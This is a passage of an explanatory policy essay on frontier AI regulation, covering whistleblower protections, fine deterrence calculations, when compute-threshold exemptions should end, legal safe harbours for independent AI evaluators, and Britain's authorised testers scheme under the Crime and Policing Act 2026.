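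The special whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an undeclared training run may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has accepted confidential reports online since November 2025.

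None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representative Trahan released an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

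### When a fine deters

New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Both states' fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company above the compute threshold has duties but doesn't face these fines for neglecting them. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. An earlier Senate bill would have banned the release of advanced models outside a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

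An authority that audits only some developers has two ways to miss a breach, so the earlier condition for a fine to deter becomes

q × d × F > G

where q is the share of developers that the authority audits, d is the chance that an audit finds the breach, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach. If an authority audits 5 per cent of developers, an audit finds half of all breaches and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $25,000. That might worry a small laboratory, but a large developer could spend more on a single afternoon of computing.

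Suppose that skipping some safety work lets a large developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million. With the same audits, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. The table shows the effect of fining it $1 million a day for a 180-day breach, first with the same audits and then with better ones.

| Share audited | Chance of finding the breach | Fine | Expected penalty |
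|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $1 million | $25,000 |
| 5% | 50% | $180 million | $4.5 million |
| 100% | 50% | $180 million | $90 million |
| 100% | 80% | $180 million | $144 million |

Only the last row exceeds the $100 million gain. Auditing every large developer is feasible because there are so few of them. Representative Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Raising d is harder because it requires auditors who understand the work and can see the company's internal records.

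Whistleblowers can help as much as auditors. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an employee reports the breach, whether or not the authority audits the company. With the weak audits in the second row, this raises the total chance of discovery from 2.5 per cent to 22 per cent (1 − 0.975 × 0.8), and the expected penalty from $4.5 million to almost $40 million. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but protecting employees costs little, so even a much smaller increase would be worthwhile.

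All these calculations depend on the authority knowing whom to audit. The audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act apply to developers above the threshold, and nobody routinely checks claims to be below it. If a company falsely claims to be below it, q is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty, however large the fine.

An authority could fix much of this without auditing thousands of laboratories. It could use chip sales and cloud records to list the organisations with enough computing power to cross the threshold, then ask those that haven't registered to explain how they use it. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the list would be short. It would miss developers who used smuggled chips, and it wouldn't cover powerful models trained below the threshold, which according to Kaplan include some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026.

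### What should end an exemption

A project that qualifies for an exemption when it begins can stop qualifying later. Release is the easiest change for outsiders to notice, but weights cannot be recalled once a developer posts them, so checking whether the exemption still applies has to be required before release. A university could do this with a short form recording who will get the model, how much compute the training took and which dangerous abilities the group tested for.

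A commercial transfer is less visible. If a university sells a model to a company, perhaps only the two of them know, and the company may have very different plans for it. The seller is better placed than the buyer to notify the authority, since it knows how it trained the model and has already claimed the exemption. New York's earlier rule for outright sales sensibly moved the duties to the buyer, but an authority can't enforce duties on a buyer it doesn't know about.

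A model can cross a compute threshold gradually. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and later continues the training twice, using the same amount each time. No single stage crosses the American threshold, but the state laws apply it to the total, which is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceeds it. The start-up can anticipate this if it keeps a running total for each model. A cloud company could also warn it, unless the start-up had changed providers or owned the chips.

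An unexpected capability is the most important reason to end an exemption and the hardest for outsiders to notice. Only someone who tests for it will find it, and before release that is usually the developer. In the EU, the scientific panel can alert the AI Office about a model with such a capability, and the Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, but both steps require the model to be on the market. The American state laws define frontier models by compute, so a discovery about what a smaller model can do doesn't change its status. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power doesn't cover the smaller model either, because it applies only to frontier models.

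A developer who expects to lose the exemption by reporting a dangerous result has a reason not to look for one. An authority could weaken that reason by imposing only light duties at first, such as securing the weights, delaying release and notifying the authority within a few days. It could also promise not to penalise the developer for work done before the discovery. The developer would still lose some time, but much less than if it had to stop and apply for a licence.

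### A safe harbour for outside testers

People outside the company that makes a model find many of the model's faults, but testing for them can break the company's rules. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it to, and the company may suspend their account or even sue them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its policy on disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such testing. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who sends the same request, the paper suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers beforehand, or that companies could offer a fair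 appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt researchers from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks, so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. In October the Office recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms of service and account suspensions, not the ban. An exemption would therefore not have solved the problem that Longpre and colleagues described, which only the companies or a new law could solve.

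The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and not misusing personal data. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt.

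A company's safe harbour promise can protect a tester only from that company. OpenAI could promise not to sue somebody who tests its agents, but it couldn't waive Hugging Face's right to sue if the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can't waive the criminal law either. A safe harbour also does little for research on open models, because people who run a model on their own computers have no account to lose. It is most useful for closed models and for tests in which the worst result is an offensive or dangerous answer that the tester can keep private.

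### Britain's authorised testers

Some tests need a statute because their results are illegal to possess. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess an image of child sexual abuse, including an AI-generated one. A developer therefore couldn't check whether a model would produce such images, as DIGIT explains, and charities could only get images removed after someone had made them.

In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to let "authorised testers" run these checks. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) describes the testers as technology companies and child protection charities. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, had reported that the amount of AI-generated abuse material it handled had doubled in a year.

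The scheme is a licence rather than an exemption, because a tester needs official permission before starting. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the same Act creates an offence for AI models optimised to produce abuse images. The Act therefore prohibits building such models and lets selected people check that ordinary models can't produce these images.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Royal Assent by itself doesn't protect anyone, so before running a test, a company or charity needs to confirm that the testing provisions are in force and that its own authorisation covers the work.

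A short list of testers is sensible here because every successful test creates an illegal image, and few people need to do the work. It would not suit most AI safety research, which is valuable partly because many people try different things. It might suit tests of whether a model can give complete instructions for a biological weapon, since the answers could be dangerous if they leaked. An authority could approve a few laboratories with secure computers to run those tests, and let everyone else study the model's refusals without producing the instructions.
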